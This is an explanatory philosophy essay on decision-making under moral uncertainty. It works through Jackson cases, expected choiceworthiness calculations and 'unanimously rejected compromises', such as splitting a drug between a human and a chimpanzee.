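# Choosing a compromise that every moral theory you take seriously judges wrong

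## Background: acting when the facts or the moral theory are uncertain

Many debates in ethics rely on imagined cases in which the person choosing knows every relevant fact. Real people seldom do, and philosophers have written a great deal about how they ought to choose when they do not. The philosopher Frank Jackson published one of the standard examples in 1991. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a skin complaint that is a nuisance but not dangerous. She has three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure John completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which.

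The numbers in the table below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. A complete cure counts for +100, a partial cure for +90 and John's death for −100. Jill thinks B and C are equally likely to be the cure.

| | B is the cure (50%) | C is the cure (50%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Partly cured: +90 | Partly cured: +90 | 90 |
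| Drug B | Cured: +100 | Dead: −100 | 0 |
| Drug C | Dead: −100 | Cured: +100 | 0 |

The expected utility of a drug is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For drug B that is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. For drug A it is 90, whatever is true of the other two drugs, so Jill should prescribe A. If anything, the case for A is stronger than the table suggests, since few people think a death is only as bad as curing a rash is good. Even with the table's values, Jill would have to be more than 95% sure that B was the cure before B had the higher expected utility. If John's death had a value of −10,000, she would have to be more than 99.9% sure.

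This advice is odd because Jill knows, when she prescribes A, that it is not the best of the three drugs. Whichever of B and C is the cure would do John more good. She therefore cannot be choosing A by asking which drug is most likely to be best. B and C each have an even chance of being best and A has none, so if she went by that question, she would pick B or C at random and risk John's life. If she gave him B and it happened to cure him, we would still blame her for it.

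Regan (1980) gave an earlier example with the same structure as Jackson's doctor case, in an endnote to *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. If both push, or neither does, the result is worth 10 units; if only one pushes, it is worth nothing. Whiff can also override, which yields 9 units whatever Poof does. Suppose Whiff thinks Poof equally likely to push or not. Pushing and not pushing then each have an expected value of 5, and overriding has a value of 9. Whiff should therefore override, although, as Regan observed, overriding "cannot possibly be the best act in the circumstances".

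Derek Parfit had read Regan's manuscript for the publisher, and he later presented a version of the problem set in a mine in his unpublished paper *What We Together Do* (1988). Ten miners are in one of two shafts, floodwater is rising, and a rescuer who doesn't know which shaft they are in can close one of three gates. Closing the first or second gate would save all ten or none, depending on where they are, while closing the third would save nine for certain. Parfit judged that the rescuer ought to close the third gate. He called this act subjectively right, meaning right given what the rescuer has reason to believe, but certain to be objectively wrong, meaning wrong given all the facts.

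The numbers in the miners case vary between versions. In Muñoz and Spencer's *Knowledge of Objective ‘Oughts’*, a disaster has trapped 100 miners together in one of two shafts, and the rescuer has no idea which. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all 100, but blocking the other sends all the floodwater into theirs and drowns them. If the rescuer blocks neither, both shafts partly flood and 10 miners die. Blocking a shaft at random saves 50 miners on average, while leaving both open is certain to save 90. The rescuer should therefore leave both open until the evidence makes it more than 90% likely that the miners are in a particular shaft.

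Hindsight does not seem to change this. In *The Case of the Miners*, Andrić (2013) asks what we would think of a rescuer who blocked a shaft without knowing where the miners were, happened to choose the right one and saved everyone. We would be glad of the outcome but still think the rescuer had exposed the miners to an irresponsible risk. Philosophers call choices like this Jackson cases. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) use Claire Field's definition, in which the agent should choose an option they know is not the best, and would be unacceptably reckless to choose anything else.

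### When the doubt is about morality

Jill is uncertain only about pharmacology. She has no doubt that killing John would be terrible and that curing him would be good. Other people know the facts and are still unsure what they ought to do. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) begins with Alice, who could spend £20 on a pleasant meal out or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if Alice knows exactly what the money would do in either case, she may not know whether it is permissible to buy the meal, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Moral uncertainty is having some confidence in more than one moral theory, and it can remain even when one knows all the non-moral facts.

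MacAskill and colleagues think moral uncertainty ought to be common. Ethics is hard, and people who have thought about it equally long and well come to different conclusions. People are also overconfident. In experiments, subjects who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time, and it would be surprising if people weren't overconfident about morality too.

Theologians debated the problem long before philosophers did. In the seventeenth century the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Some Jesuits held the more lenient view that one may perform an act if the principle permitting it is at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Interest in the question revived towards the end of the twentieth century, often in discussions of abortion, and has been steady since Ted Lockhart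 published a book on it in 2000.

Most of the modern discussion uses two technical terms, credence and choiceworthiness. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in utilitarianism, the theory that one should bring about as much welfare as possible, thinks it 70% likely to be true. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a given moral theory, expressed as a number where the theory allows it. The term also applies to theories that don't judge options only by their consequences. For example, a theory might permit killing an innocent person only to save a thousand or more others. One natural way to represent this theory is to give a killing a thousand times the weight of a death that one fails to prevent.

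### Wrong by a hair

An option is wrong on a theory if the theory does not permit it. A maximizing theory permits only the options with the greatest choiceworthiness, so on such a theory "wrong" means "not among the best". MacAskill and colleagues use the word this way through nearly all of their book, and it covers much more than it does in ordinary speech. Suppose that on some maximizing theory Alice has three options, with choiceworthiness 100, 99 and 0. The second and third options are both wrong, even though the second falls short of the best by 1 and the third by 100. By the same standard, a rescuer who knew where the miners were and saved 90 of them when it was possible to save 100 would have acted wrongly.

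The step from "slightly less than best" to "slightly wrong" is valid only for maximizing theories. Most people's everyday morality permits doing somewhat less than the best. For example, Alice may keep a little money for herself without doing anything wrong, even if giving it away would do more good.

### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The best-known proposal for acting under moral uncertainty takes over the method that served for Jill's drugs and puts moral theories where the medical possibilities were. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) means choosing the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across theories, each weighted by one's credence in it. Write C(T₁) for the agent's credence in theory T₁, and CW₁(A) for the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory, and so on for the other theories up to Tₙ. The expected choiceworthiness of A is then

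EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

For each option, one multiplies the strength of the reasons for it under each theory by the probability one gives that theory, then adds the products. One chooses the option with the largest total.

MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule largely by analogy. People are uncertain about many kinds of propositions, including biological and non-biological ones, and necessary and contingent ones, and nobody thinks each kind needs its own theory of choice. They argue that making an exception for moral propositions would be arbitrary. Since expected utility is the standard treatment of uncertainty about facts, they conclude that expected choiceworthiness should be the standard for uncertainty about morality.

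A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with numbers added here, illustrates the rule. An agent can do something that would benefit a human very slightly but massively harm animals of a certain species. She has a credence of 0.51 that these animals have no moral standing, in which case harm to them does not matter, and 0.49 that they have full standing. Suppose the human benefit is worth 1 and the harm, if it counts, is worth −100.

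| | Animals have no standing (51%) | Animals have full standing (49%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −99 | −48 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected choiceworthiness of acting is 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × (−99) = 0.51 − 48.51 = −48. Refraining comes to 0, so under MEC the agent should refrain, even though she thinks it slightly more likely than not that refraining is wrong. This is because wrongly refraining is only 1 unit worse than acting, while wrongly acting is 99 units worse than refraining. Acting would have the higher expected choiceworthiness only if her credence in the animals' standing fell below 1%.

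### The need for a common unit

The calculation requires each theory to specify how much better one option is than another. A ranking is not enough, because it doesn't give the distances between options, and an expected value can't be calculated without them. The theories also have to share a unit, so that a difference of one point on one theory matters as much as a difference of one point on another. In the example, the unit is the benefit to the human being, which is worth 1 whether or not the animals have standing, and the harm to the animals is measured in that unit.

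Remove that anchor and the answer can flip. Divide every number in the full-standing column by 100, so that acting scores −0.99. Taken by itself the theory is exactly what it was, with acting still wrong and every difference between options in the same proportion to every other. Yet acting now has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.51 − 0.4851, or about 0.02, and beats refraining. (Adding a fixed amount to a whole column does no such damage, because it raises the average of every option equally.)

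Often there is no obvious anchor for comparing two theories. Suppose someone divides her credence between utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent, and she can save five people by killing one. To apply MEC, she has to know whether a net loss of four lives matters more under utilitarianism than breaking the prohibition does under the other theory. Some philosophers, including Edward Gracely and Brian Hedden, think such questions have no answer and reject MEC for that reason. Kaczmarek and colleagues also see this as a weak point in the analogy with ordinary uncertainty. A gambler can measure every result at the casino in dollars, but it is far from obvious what the equivalent unit would be in morality.

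Defenders of MEC have several replies. Some look for a value on which two theories agree and build a common scale from it, as in the human welfare example above. Others hold that all moral theories place options on one universal scale of choiceworthiness and differ only in where they place them. A third group statistically adjusts the values each theory assigns so that every theory has the same overall spread. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the comparison often makes sense, and they defend MEC in its plain form only for cases where it does.

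In the example of the animals, each option was best according to some theory the agent took seriously, so whichever she chose, she had a fair chance of doing exactly the right thing. Jill had no such chance with drug A. The two hypotheses in her table were about drugs, but the arithmetic would be the same if they were about morality. MacAskill and colleagues describe a case of moral uncertainty in which another doctor, Susan, has one vial of medicine for a human being and a chimpanzee and is unsure how much a chimpanzee's welfare matters.

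## When a compromise is wrong on every theory and still comes out best

Susan's human patient, Anne, and the chimpanzee, Charlotte, have the same condition and will soon die without the drug. If Anne gets the whole vial, she will survive with a disability, at half the welfare she would have in good health. If Charlotte gets it, she will recover completely. If Susan splits the drug, both will survive, each with slightly less than half the welfare of a healthy life. Susan is certain that she should combine welfare by adding it up. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare has no moral value and that it has the same value as a human's, and she has to act now.

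MacAskill and colleagues measure welfare on a scale where full health is 100. The whole vial would bring Anne's welfare to 50 or Charlotte's to 100, and splitting it would bring each to 49. On each view, the choiceworthiness of each of the three options is the sum of the welfare that counts on that view.

| | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (50%) | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully (50%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
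|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The expected choiceworthiness of splitting is 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 98 = 73.5, well above the other two options, so under MEC Susan should split the drug. But splitting is wrong on both views. If chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, giving Anne everything would be better by 1, and if it counts fully, giving Charlotte everything would be better by 2. MacAskill and colleagues stipulate that chimpanzee welfare in fact counts fully, so the right act is to give Charlotte the whole vial. They still think it would be morally reckless of Susan to do so, since for all she knows she would be letting Anne die for something worthless.

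Giving Anne the whole vial is risky even though it scores 50 on both views, because 50 is the best Susan can do on one view and the worst she can do on the other. The risk is easier to see if the table shows how far each option falls short of the best one on each view.

| | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (50%) | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully (50%) | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 0 | 50 | 25 |
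| Split | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 50 | 0 | 25 |

The two tables always rank the options the same way. If Susan always did the best thing, she would score either 50 or 100, for an average of 75. An option's expected choiceworthiness is 75 minus its average shortfall. Splitting has the highest expected choiceworthiness because its average shortfall is the smallest, even though it is the only option certain to fall short.

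### The definition

Susan's split is a unanimously rejected compromise, which means that it is slightly wrong on every theory in which she has credence, while every alternative is gravely wrong on at least one of them.

These conditions are close to those Field gives for Jackson cases in *Recklessness and Uncertainty* (2019). The main difference is that Field's criteria require that the agent ought to choose the option she knows is not the best, whereas the definition of a unanimously rejected compromise only describes how the theories rate the options. So someone can agree that Susan's split meets the definition and still deny that she ought to choose it.

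There can be a reason to choose an option that every theory rejects, but only if the theories don't all prefer the same alternative. MacAskill and colleagues describe a diner, Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She is inclined to think that animal welfare has no moral value but gives some credence to the view that it does. The risotto is permissible on both views and the foie gras on only one, so she gains nothing by ordering the foie gras and may do wrong. Susan has no option that is permissible on both views. Compared with the split, giving Anne everything is better by 1 on one view and worse by 48 on the other, and giving Charlotte everything is better by 2 on one view and worse by 49 on the other.

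If a theory only ranks options, it can't represent any of them as only slightly wrong. Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, imagines someone who can give $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, give it $4,999, or bomb a school. Such a theory could rank the options in that order, but it couldn't represent the second as a little worse than the first and the third as far worse. Carr doubts that it could ever be rational to have any credence in a theory so limited. A theory has to distinguish small shortfalls from large ones, but it doesn't need exact numbers to do so.

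Real choices often include more than one compromise. Susan could presumably give Anne 60% of the drug and Charlotte 40%, which might not be gravely wrong on either view. In such cases, the requirement that the alternatives be gravely wrong applies only to options that are not compromises.

### How sure Susan would have to be

So far Susan has had equal credence in the two views. Let p be her credence that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, so that 1 − p is her credence that it counts fully. The expected choiceworthiness of each option is then:

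- All to Anne: 50p + 50(1 − p) = 50
- Split: 49p + 98(1 − p) = 98 − 49p
- All to Charlotte: 0p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 100p

Splitting the drug beats giving it all to Anne when 98 − 49p > 50, or p < 48/49 (about 0.98). It beats giving it all to Charlotte when 98 − 49p > 100 − 100p, or p > 2/51 (about 0.04). Susan should therefore split the drug unless she is at least about 98% sure that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing or at least about 96% sure that it counts fully.

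This is a very wide range. According to MEC, even someone who is 90% confident that chimpanzees don't matter morally should give Charlotte half the drug. Splitting it has an expected choiceworthiness of 53.9, compared with 50 for giving Anne everything, because Anne loses only 1 point if chimpanzees don't matter, and splitting does an extra 48 points of good if they do.

The same reasoning applies to other cases with two theories, equal credence and a common unit. A compromise has the highest expected choiceworthiness if its shortfalls on the two theories add up to less than the shortfall of either alternative on the theory that condemns it. In Susan's case, the split's shortfalls add up to 3, and each alternative has a shortfall of 50.

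### How exactly the two theories must be compared

These results depend on a common unit. Susan's two views have an obvious one, since both give Anne's welfare the same value and disagree only about Charlotte's. Some other methods of comparison give the same result here. For example, Ted Lockhart proposed scaling theories so that the best and worst available options are equally far apart on each. They are already 50 apart on both of Susan's views.

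Suppose, however, that someone disputes the comparison. They might think that if chimpanzees count, moral concern is spread over more individuals and each one, including Anne, matters less. To allow for this, multiply every number in the second column by a positive factor k. At equal credence, the expected choiceworthiness of each option becomes:

- All to Anne: 25 + 25k
- Split: 24.5 + 49k
- All to Charlotte: 50k

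Splitting the drug beats giving it all to Anne when 24k > 0.5, so k must be more than 1/48. It beats giving it all to Charlotte when k is less than 24.5. If each individual matters half as much on the second view, for instance, k is 1/2 and the split scores 49, compared with 37.5 for Anne and 25 for Charlotte. Susan should still split the drug if the second theory's units are 10 times smaller or larger than they first appeared. A factor of 100 in either direction would change the answer, as dividing one column by 100 did in the earlier case of the woman who could benefit a human being slightly by harming animals.

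Credences and units affect the result only through k × (1 − p)/p, the scale of the second theory multiplied by how likely Susan thinks it is relative to the first. Splitting comes out best whenever this quantity is between 1/48 and 24.5. If Susan is 90% sure that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, splitting is best for any k from about 0.19 to 220. The answer is then less secure in one direction, because shrinking the second theory's units by a factor of 10 would now change it.

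This robustness is useful because many philosophers think that moral theories can be compared only roughly. Carr suggests representing a rough comparison by a set of acceptable scales. These scales may disagree about which option is best, so one also needs a rule for choosing. Isaac Levi proposed a rule on which an option is admissible if it has the highest expected choiceworthiness, or ties for it, on at least one acceptable scale. If every acceptable value of k is between 1/48 and 24.5, splitting is the only admissible option. Rules that judge each option by its lowest expected choiceworthiness across the scales, or by its highest, also favour splitting in that case.

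Some comparison between the two views is still necessary. If they were completely incomparable, every positive value of k would be acceptable, and all three options would be admissible.

### Other cases

The uncertainty can be about what is good for oneself. Suppose Rebecca is unsure whether pleasure or self-realization makes a life go well, and she has three lives to choose from. The first would be full of pleasure but leave her talents undeveloped, the second would develop them fully but be rather joyless, and the third would offer nearly as much of both goods. If the lives score 10, 0 and 9 on the pleasure view and 0, 10 and 9 on the self-realization view, the figures are the same as in Parfit's version of the mine case, where the rescuer could save ten miners, none or nine. If she gives the two views equal credence, the mixed life has an expected value of 9 and the others have 5. The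 mixed life remains the best choice as long as her credence in each view is between 10% and 90%. On either view, it is "wrong" only in the sense that she ought, for her own sake, to choose a better one.

Kaczmarek and colleagues return to the flooded mine in a case they call Mining Safari. Ten giraffes are trapped in shaft A and twenty canaries in shaft B. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns all those in the other. If the rescuer blocks neither, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. The rescuer knows all this but is equally torn between two views of how much animals matter. On Peter Singer's utilitarianism, every animal with moral standing has the same status, so a canary's life is worth as much as a giraffe's. On Shelly Kagan's hierarchical view, canaries have a lower status, and in this example saving one is worth a quarter as much as saving a giraffe.

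| | Singer's view (50%) | Kagan's view (50%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 | 13.5 |

Blocking neither shaft is wrong on both views but has the highest expected choiceworthiness. The figures used here for that option differ from those in the version published in *Ergo* in August 2025, which gives it 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's. Those numbers don't fit the story, because 6 giraffes and 12 canaries are worth 6 + 12 = 18 on Singer's view and 6 + 12/4 = 9 on Kagan's. Getting 16 and 8 would require 5⅓ giraffes and 10⅔ canaries to survive.

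With the published figures of 16 and 8, blocking neither shaft has an expected choiceworthiness of 12, and under MEC the rescuer should block shaft B and let the giraffes drown. With equal credences, the compromise beats blocking B only if its shortfalls add up to less than 5, which is the shortfall of blocking B on Kagan's view. They add up to 2 + 1 = 3 on the corrected figures but to 4 + 2 = 6 on the published ones.

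Even on the corrected figures, the answer is less secure than in Susan's case. Blocking neither shaft comes out best only if the rescuer's credence in Singer's view is between 1/9 and 2/3. At equal credence, it comes out best only if the values on Kagan's view are multiplied by a factor between 1/2 and 8. The table gives a giraffe's life a value of 1 on both views. It would be equally reasonable to give a canary's life the same value on both views instead, so that on Kagan's view a canary is worth 1 and a giraffe 4. That multiplies Kagan's column by four, and the compromise still wins, by 27 to 25 for blocking shaft A. On the published figures, the rescuer should block B if a giraffe's life has the same value on both views, and A if a canary's does.

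A compromise can also come out best when it is more than slightly wrong. In Procreation, another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a different Jane wants to give away her life savings. She could fund a fertility programme that would lead to two more births, or a contraception programme that would lead to two fewer pregnancies. She is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which extra happy people make the world better, and anti-natalism, which opposes bringing people into existence. Each theory strongly favours one programme and opposes the other just as strongly. She could also pay for bed nets through the Against Malaria Foundation. On both theories there is some reason to do this, but it is wrong when something better is available. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should give all the money to the foundation.

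Kaczmarek and colleagues don't assign numbers, but suppose each programme is worth +10 on the theory that favours it and −10 on the other, and that bed nets are worth b on both. At equal credence, each programme has an expected choiceworthiness of 0 and bed nets have b, so bed nets win if they do any good at all. But if b is only 1, bed nets fall 9 short of the best option on both theories, which is hard to call slightly wrong. The result is also fragile, since Jane should switch to one of the programmes once she is more than 55% confident in the theory that favours it. If b is 9, the shortfall is only 1 and she should switch only above 95%. The paper contrasts "strong" reasons for the programmes with "some" reason for bed nets, so its case seems closer to the first version, in which every theory Jane takes seriously judges bed nets more than slightly wrong.

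The same is true of a voting example in Field. Bill has the deciding vote in an election between an Equality party, a Freedom party and an Other party. Electing one of the first two would be very good and electing the other would be a disaster, but he doesn't know which is which because he can't tell whether equality or freedom matters more. The Other party would do no great harm and might make public services a little more efficient. Field thinks Bill ought to vote for it because it's the least risky option.

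MEC barely supports this advice. In Field's general table for Jackson cases, the risky options score +100 or −100 and the safe one scores 0. At equal credence, all three have an expected value of 0, so MEC is indifferent between them. If more efficient public services are worth 1, MEC favors the Other party, but only while Bill's credence that equality matters more is between 49.5% and 50.5%. Defending Field's verdict over a wider range requires giving extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes, which plain MEC doesn't do.

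Field's second example is closer to medical practice. Tanishka's patient has Body Integrity Identity Disorder, a condition in which a healthy limb feels as if it belongs to someone else, and has asked her to amputate his leg. She is unsure whether respecting his autonomy matters more than avoiding harm. If it does, she should amputate; otherwise she should refuse and keep him under surveillance, since patients with the disorder sometimes try to remove the limb themselves. Her third option is to refer him for psychiatric therapy, which is unlikely to cure him but will probably relieve some symptoms. The amount of relief determines whether therapy is a compromise like Susan's split. If therapy helped a great deal, it would be close to the best option on either view, but if it hardly helped, Tanishka would be in much the same position as Bill.

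### Paying for moral advice

Susan could also respond to her doubt by finding out more. MacAskill and colleagues suppose that she will think hard about ethics in the future, and that she can pay $5 for a letter in which her future self explains what she will come to believe about human and chimpanzee welfare, and why. It seems clear that she should pay the $5 and read the letter before deciding what to do with the drug.

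No moral view in which Susan has credence supports buying the letter first. On each view, the best option is to keep the $5 and give the whole vial away immediately, to Anne if chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and to Charlotte if it counts fully. MacAskill and colleagues rule out some easy replies with two stipulations. Susan is sure some form of utilitarianism is true, so moral knowledge has no value in itself, and she will forget the whole episode afterwards, so the letter can't improve her later decisions. Paying for advice is then certain to be slightly wrong, like splitting the drug.

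To work out how much the advice is worth, suppose it is always correct and costs c, in the same units as welfare. If Susan follows it, she will score 50 − c or 100 − c, depending on which view is true. At equal credence, that averages 75 − c. Splitting the drug without advice scores 73.5, so she should pay only if c is less than 1.5. A healthy human life is worth 100 on this scale, so $5 is presumably worth far less than 1.5, and paying is the better choice.

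If Susan couldn't split the drug, she would compare 75 − c with 50, so advice would be worth buying at any cost below 25. The compromise removes most of the value of knowing which moral view is true, because with it she loses so little by not knowing. In Procreation, the value of advice depends on how good the bed nets are. Perfect advice would bring Jane 10 − c, compared with b for the bed nets, so she should be willing to pay up to 9 for advice if b is 1, but no more than 1 if b is 9.

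Advice that is sometimes mistaken is worth less, and to Susan it may be worth nothing. If she starts with equal credence in the two views, and the letter is equally likely to be right whichever is true, her confidence in its conclusion should equal its reliability. She should then give Charlotte everything only if a letter favouring Charlotte is more than 96% reliable, and Anne everything only if a letter favouring Anne is more than 98% reliable. With a letter that was 90% reliable, she would split the drug whichever patient it favoured, so there would be no point in paying for it. This standard is demanding for advice about ethics, and it applies only because the compromise is so good. Someone in Jane's position could reasonably pay for much less reliable advice if the bed nets were worth little.

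### Compromises that fail

For a compromise between two options to win under MEC, it has to score better than halfway between them on at least one theory. If it scores exactly halfway on every theory, its expected choiceworthiness is also exactly halfway between theirs, so it can't be higher than both. For example, if each pound given to either of two charities does as much good as the one before, splitting a donation between them never has a higher expected choiceworthiness than giving everything to the better of the two. Being unsure about morality therefore doesn't generally give people a reason to look for something in the middle.

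Susan's split comes out best because Anne hardly needs the second half of the vial. The whole vial raises her welfare to 50, and half of it raises her welfare to 49. If half the vial raised her welfare only to 25, splitting would score 25 if chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and 25 + 49 = 74 if it counts fully. With equal credence in the two views, splitting would average 49.5 and giving the whole vial to either patient would average 50, so splitting would no longer be the best option.

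Dividing resources between two theories can produce a compromise that does badly on both. In Mining Safari, the rescuer could use the bricks to block part of each shaft. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that the water would then wash bricks and other debris into both shafts and kill every animal. This option scores 0 on both Singer's view and Kagan's, and both rank it last. Similarly, if Jane divided her savings equally between the fertility and contraception programmes, the extra births and the avoided ones would cancel out, and she would achieve nothing by either theory's standards. Both theories rank the bed nets higher. Some philosophers think the way to find a compromise that both theories rate highly is instead to imagine the theories bargaining with each other.

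Other half measures fail because a theory forbids even small violations. In another example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a runaway trolley is about to kill two strangers. The only way to save them both is to push George, a man with a heavy backpack, in front of it, which will kill him. The person deciding has a credence of 10% in a theory that requires pushing him and 90% in a theory that forbids it because George has a right not to be harmed in this way. A third option is to dangle George's legs over the track. The trolley will then kill the first stranger but stop before it reaches the second, and George will survive.

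Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that dangling George's legs does not even partly satisfy the theory that forbids pushing him, though it may look like a compromise between pushing him and leaving him alone. It still violates George's right, and it treats the whole of him as a mere means even though it uses only his legs. It is a poor option on the other theory too, at least if that theory requires only minimizing death and injury. One person dies whether George is pushed or dangled, and dangling him also injures a survivor. If the two acts are equally serious violations on the theory that forbids pushing, then dangling is worse than pushing on one theory and no better on the other, so no division of credence between the two theories could make it the best choice.

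## Whether anyone's beliefs leave the compromise without a defender

Susan is certain that a chimpanzee's welfare counts either for nothing or for exactly as much as a human's. Many people would say it counts for something in between, and on most such views splitting the drug isn't wrong. A compromise is unanimously rejected only if the agent has ruled out every theory that would support it, so it matters how often people do this.

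### Views between the extremes

Let w be the weight of chimpanzee welfare relative to human welfare, so that w is 0 on one of Susan's views and 1 on the other. With the welfare figures that MacAskill and colleagues use, the options score:

- All to Anne: 50
- Split: 49 + 49w
- All to Charlotte: 100w

Splitting beats giving everything to Anne when 49w > 1, or w > 1/49 (about 0.02). It beats giving everything to Charlotte when 49 > 51w, or w < 49/51 (about 0.96). For any weight between these two, splitting is the best option. Someone who is sure that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for a tenth as much as a human's has no moral uncertainty but should still split the drug, because splitting has a value of 53.9, compared with 50 for giving everything to Anne.

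Now suppose Susan thinks every weight w from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She should then be about 94% confident that splitting is right, whereas before she was certain that it was wrong. Each option still has the same expected choiceworthiness, because every score is a fixed amount plus a multiple of w, so its expected value depends only on the average of w, which is 1/2 in both cases. Under MEC, the same option is therefore best by the same margin.

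The original puzzle remains even if Susan has a little credence in the middle. Suppose she has a credence of 45% in each extreme and 10% in a weight of 1/2. Splitting is no longer certain to be wrong, but it has only a 10% chance of being right, compared with 45% for each alternative. Under MEC, splitting is still the best option, even though it is the least likely to be right. If she divided the rest of her credence equally between the extremes, she would need more than a third of it in the middle for splitting to be the option most likely to be right.

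When two theories share a unit, we can treat each option's expected choiceworthiness as its score on a third theory, the average of the two. The option that MEC favours is the best one on this third theory, which in Susan's case is the view that chimpanzee welfare counts for half. MacAskill and colleagues consider a suggestion they trace to Jacob Ross, that Susan should accept a hedge of this sort between her two theories. They reply that she has no reason to accept a theory she knows to be false. That is a good reply to Susan as they describe her, but not to someone who thinks a weight of one half might be correct. A compromise lacks a defender only if the agent can rule out the averaged theory and others close to it, and it is hard to see how anyone could be so sure about the weight of a chimpanzee's welfare.

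The range of views that support the compromise is narrower in Mining Safari, where ten giraffes are trapped in one shaft and twenty canaries in the other. Let v be the value of a canary's life relative to a giraffe's. Blocking the giraffes' shaft scores 10, blocking the canaries' shaft scores 20v, and blocking neither, which saves six giraffes and twelve canaries, scores 6 + 12v. Blocking neither is best when v is between 1/3 and 3/4. In that example v is 1 on Singer's view and 1/4 on Kagan's, so two theories that philosophers actually defend fall on opposite sides of the range. Even so, a rescuer who takes both 1/4 and 1 seriously would need a special reason to give no credence to 1/2, where blocking neither wins by 12 to 10. (Whether each value of v is a separate theory, or all of them are versions of one, is a problem for rules that follow the most probable theory.)

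### Theories that permit less than the best

So far, any option short of the best has counted as wrong, but satisficing theories permit any option that is good enough. Suppose both of Susan's views permitted any option within 5 points of the best. Both would permit the split, which falls short by at most 2, and each alternative would still be wrong on the view where it falls 50 short. Splitting would be the only option Susan could be sure was permissible, so her choice would be as easy as choosing the risotto, which no view counts as wrong. The same holds for any tolerance of at least 2 points and less than 50.

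It is less clear why a theory should permit Susan to do less than the best. She would sacrifice nothing by giving the whole vial to one patient, whereas people who think morality permits doing less than the best usually have in mind cases where doing the best requires a great sacrifice. If she knew that chimpanzee welfare counted fully and that only the total mattered, splitting the drug would lose 2 points of welfare for no reason.

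Not all theories that include supererogation, meaning acts that are good but go beyond duty, would permit the compromise either. MacAskill and colleagues divide accounts of supererogation into three types. On the first, an act is supererogatory because it has some further feature, such as being praiseworthy. On the second, it is supererogatory because it does better than equally choiceworthy acts by some other standard, such as its benefit to other people. In the versions they give, both accounts permit only the most choiceworthy acts, so neither would permit Susan's split. On the third, the best option is obligatory only if the reasons for it are sufficiently stronger than the reasons for the alternatives. This would permit the split, since the best option is only slightly better.

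Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, make an act's permissibility depend on what the agent would have to sacrifice. In their case Self Sacrifice, a trolley is about to kill five strangers, and you can stop it only by putting your legs in its path and losing them. Saving the five would be admirable but optional on a commonsense theory, whereas refusing would be seriously wrong on a more demanding one.

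The commonsense theory comes from Daniel Muñoz, who holds that people have rights over their own bodies that can justify a refusal without requiring one. The paper represents this theory by separating two kinds of strength a reason can have. Requiring strength counts towards making an option obligatory, and justifying strength counts towards making it permissible. An option is permissible if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative.

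| | Commonsense: requiring | Commonsense: justifying | Demanding: requiring | Demanding: justifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rescue | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The commonsense theory permits refusing because 10 is greater than 5, while the demanding theory forbids it because 0.5 is less than 5. But both theories have stronger requiring reasons for the rescue, so neither ranks refusing best. A theory can therefore permit an option that no theory ranks best.

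A compromise is more troubling if every theory forbids it than if every theory merely ranks something above it. Barry and Tomlin (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility*, argue that anyone in moral doubt should ask separately what it would be best to do and what it is permissible to do, because impermissible acts are especially grave and attract a special kind of blame. Choosing a compromise that some theories permit isn't knowingly doing wrong, even if every theory ranks something else above it.

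MEC can't represent the difference because it gives each option a single number on each theory. In *Supererogation, Suberogation, and Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, Sung objects that when this number includes the agent's own interests, MEC makes some supererogatory acts impermissible and some suberogatory acts, which are bad but not forbidden, obligatory. In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross also think the dominant views are incompatible with supererogation. They propose that an option is permissible if it maximizes expected utility relative to some permissible set of preferences.

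Kaczmarek and Lloyd's own solution is to average the requiring and justifying strengths separately, then apply the same test to the averages. With equal credence in the two theories, refusing has an average justifying strength of 5.25, just above the rescue's requiring strength of 5, so either choice is appropriate. If eight people were on the track, the rescue's requiring strength would be 8, and only the rescue would be appropriate.

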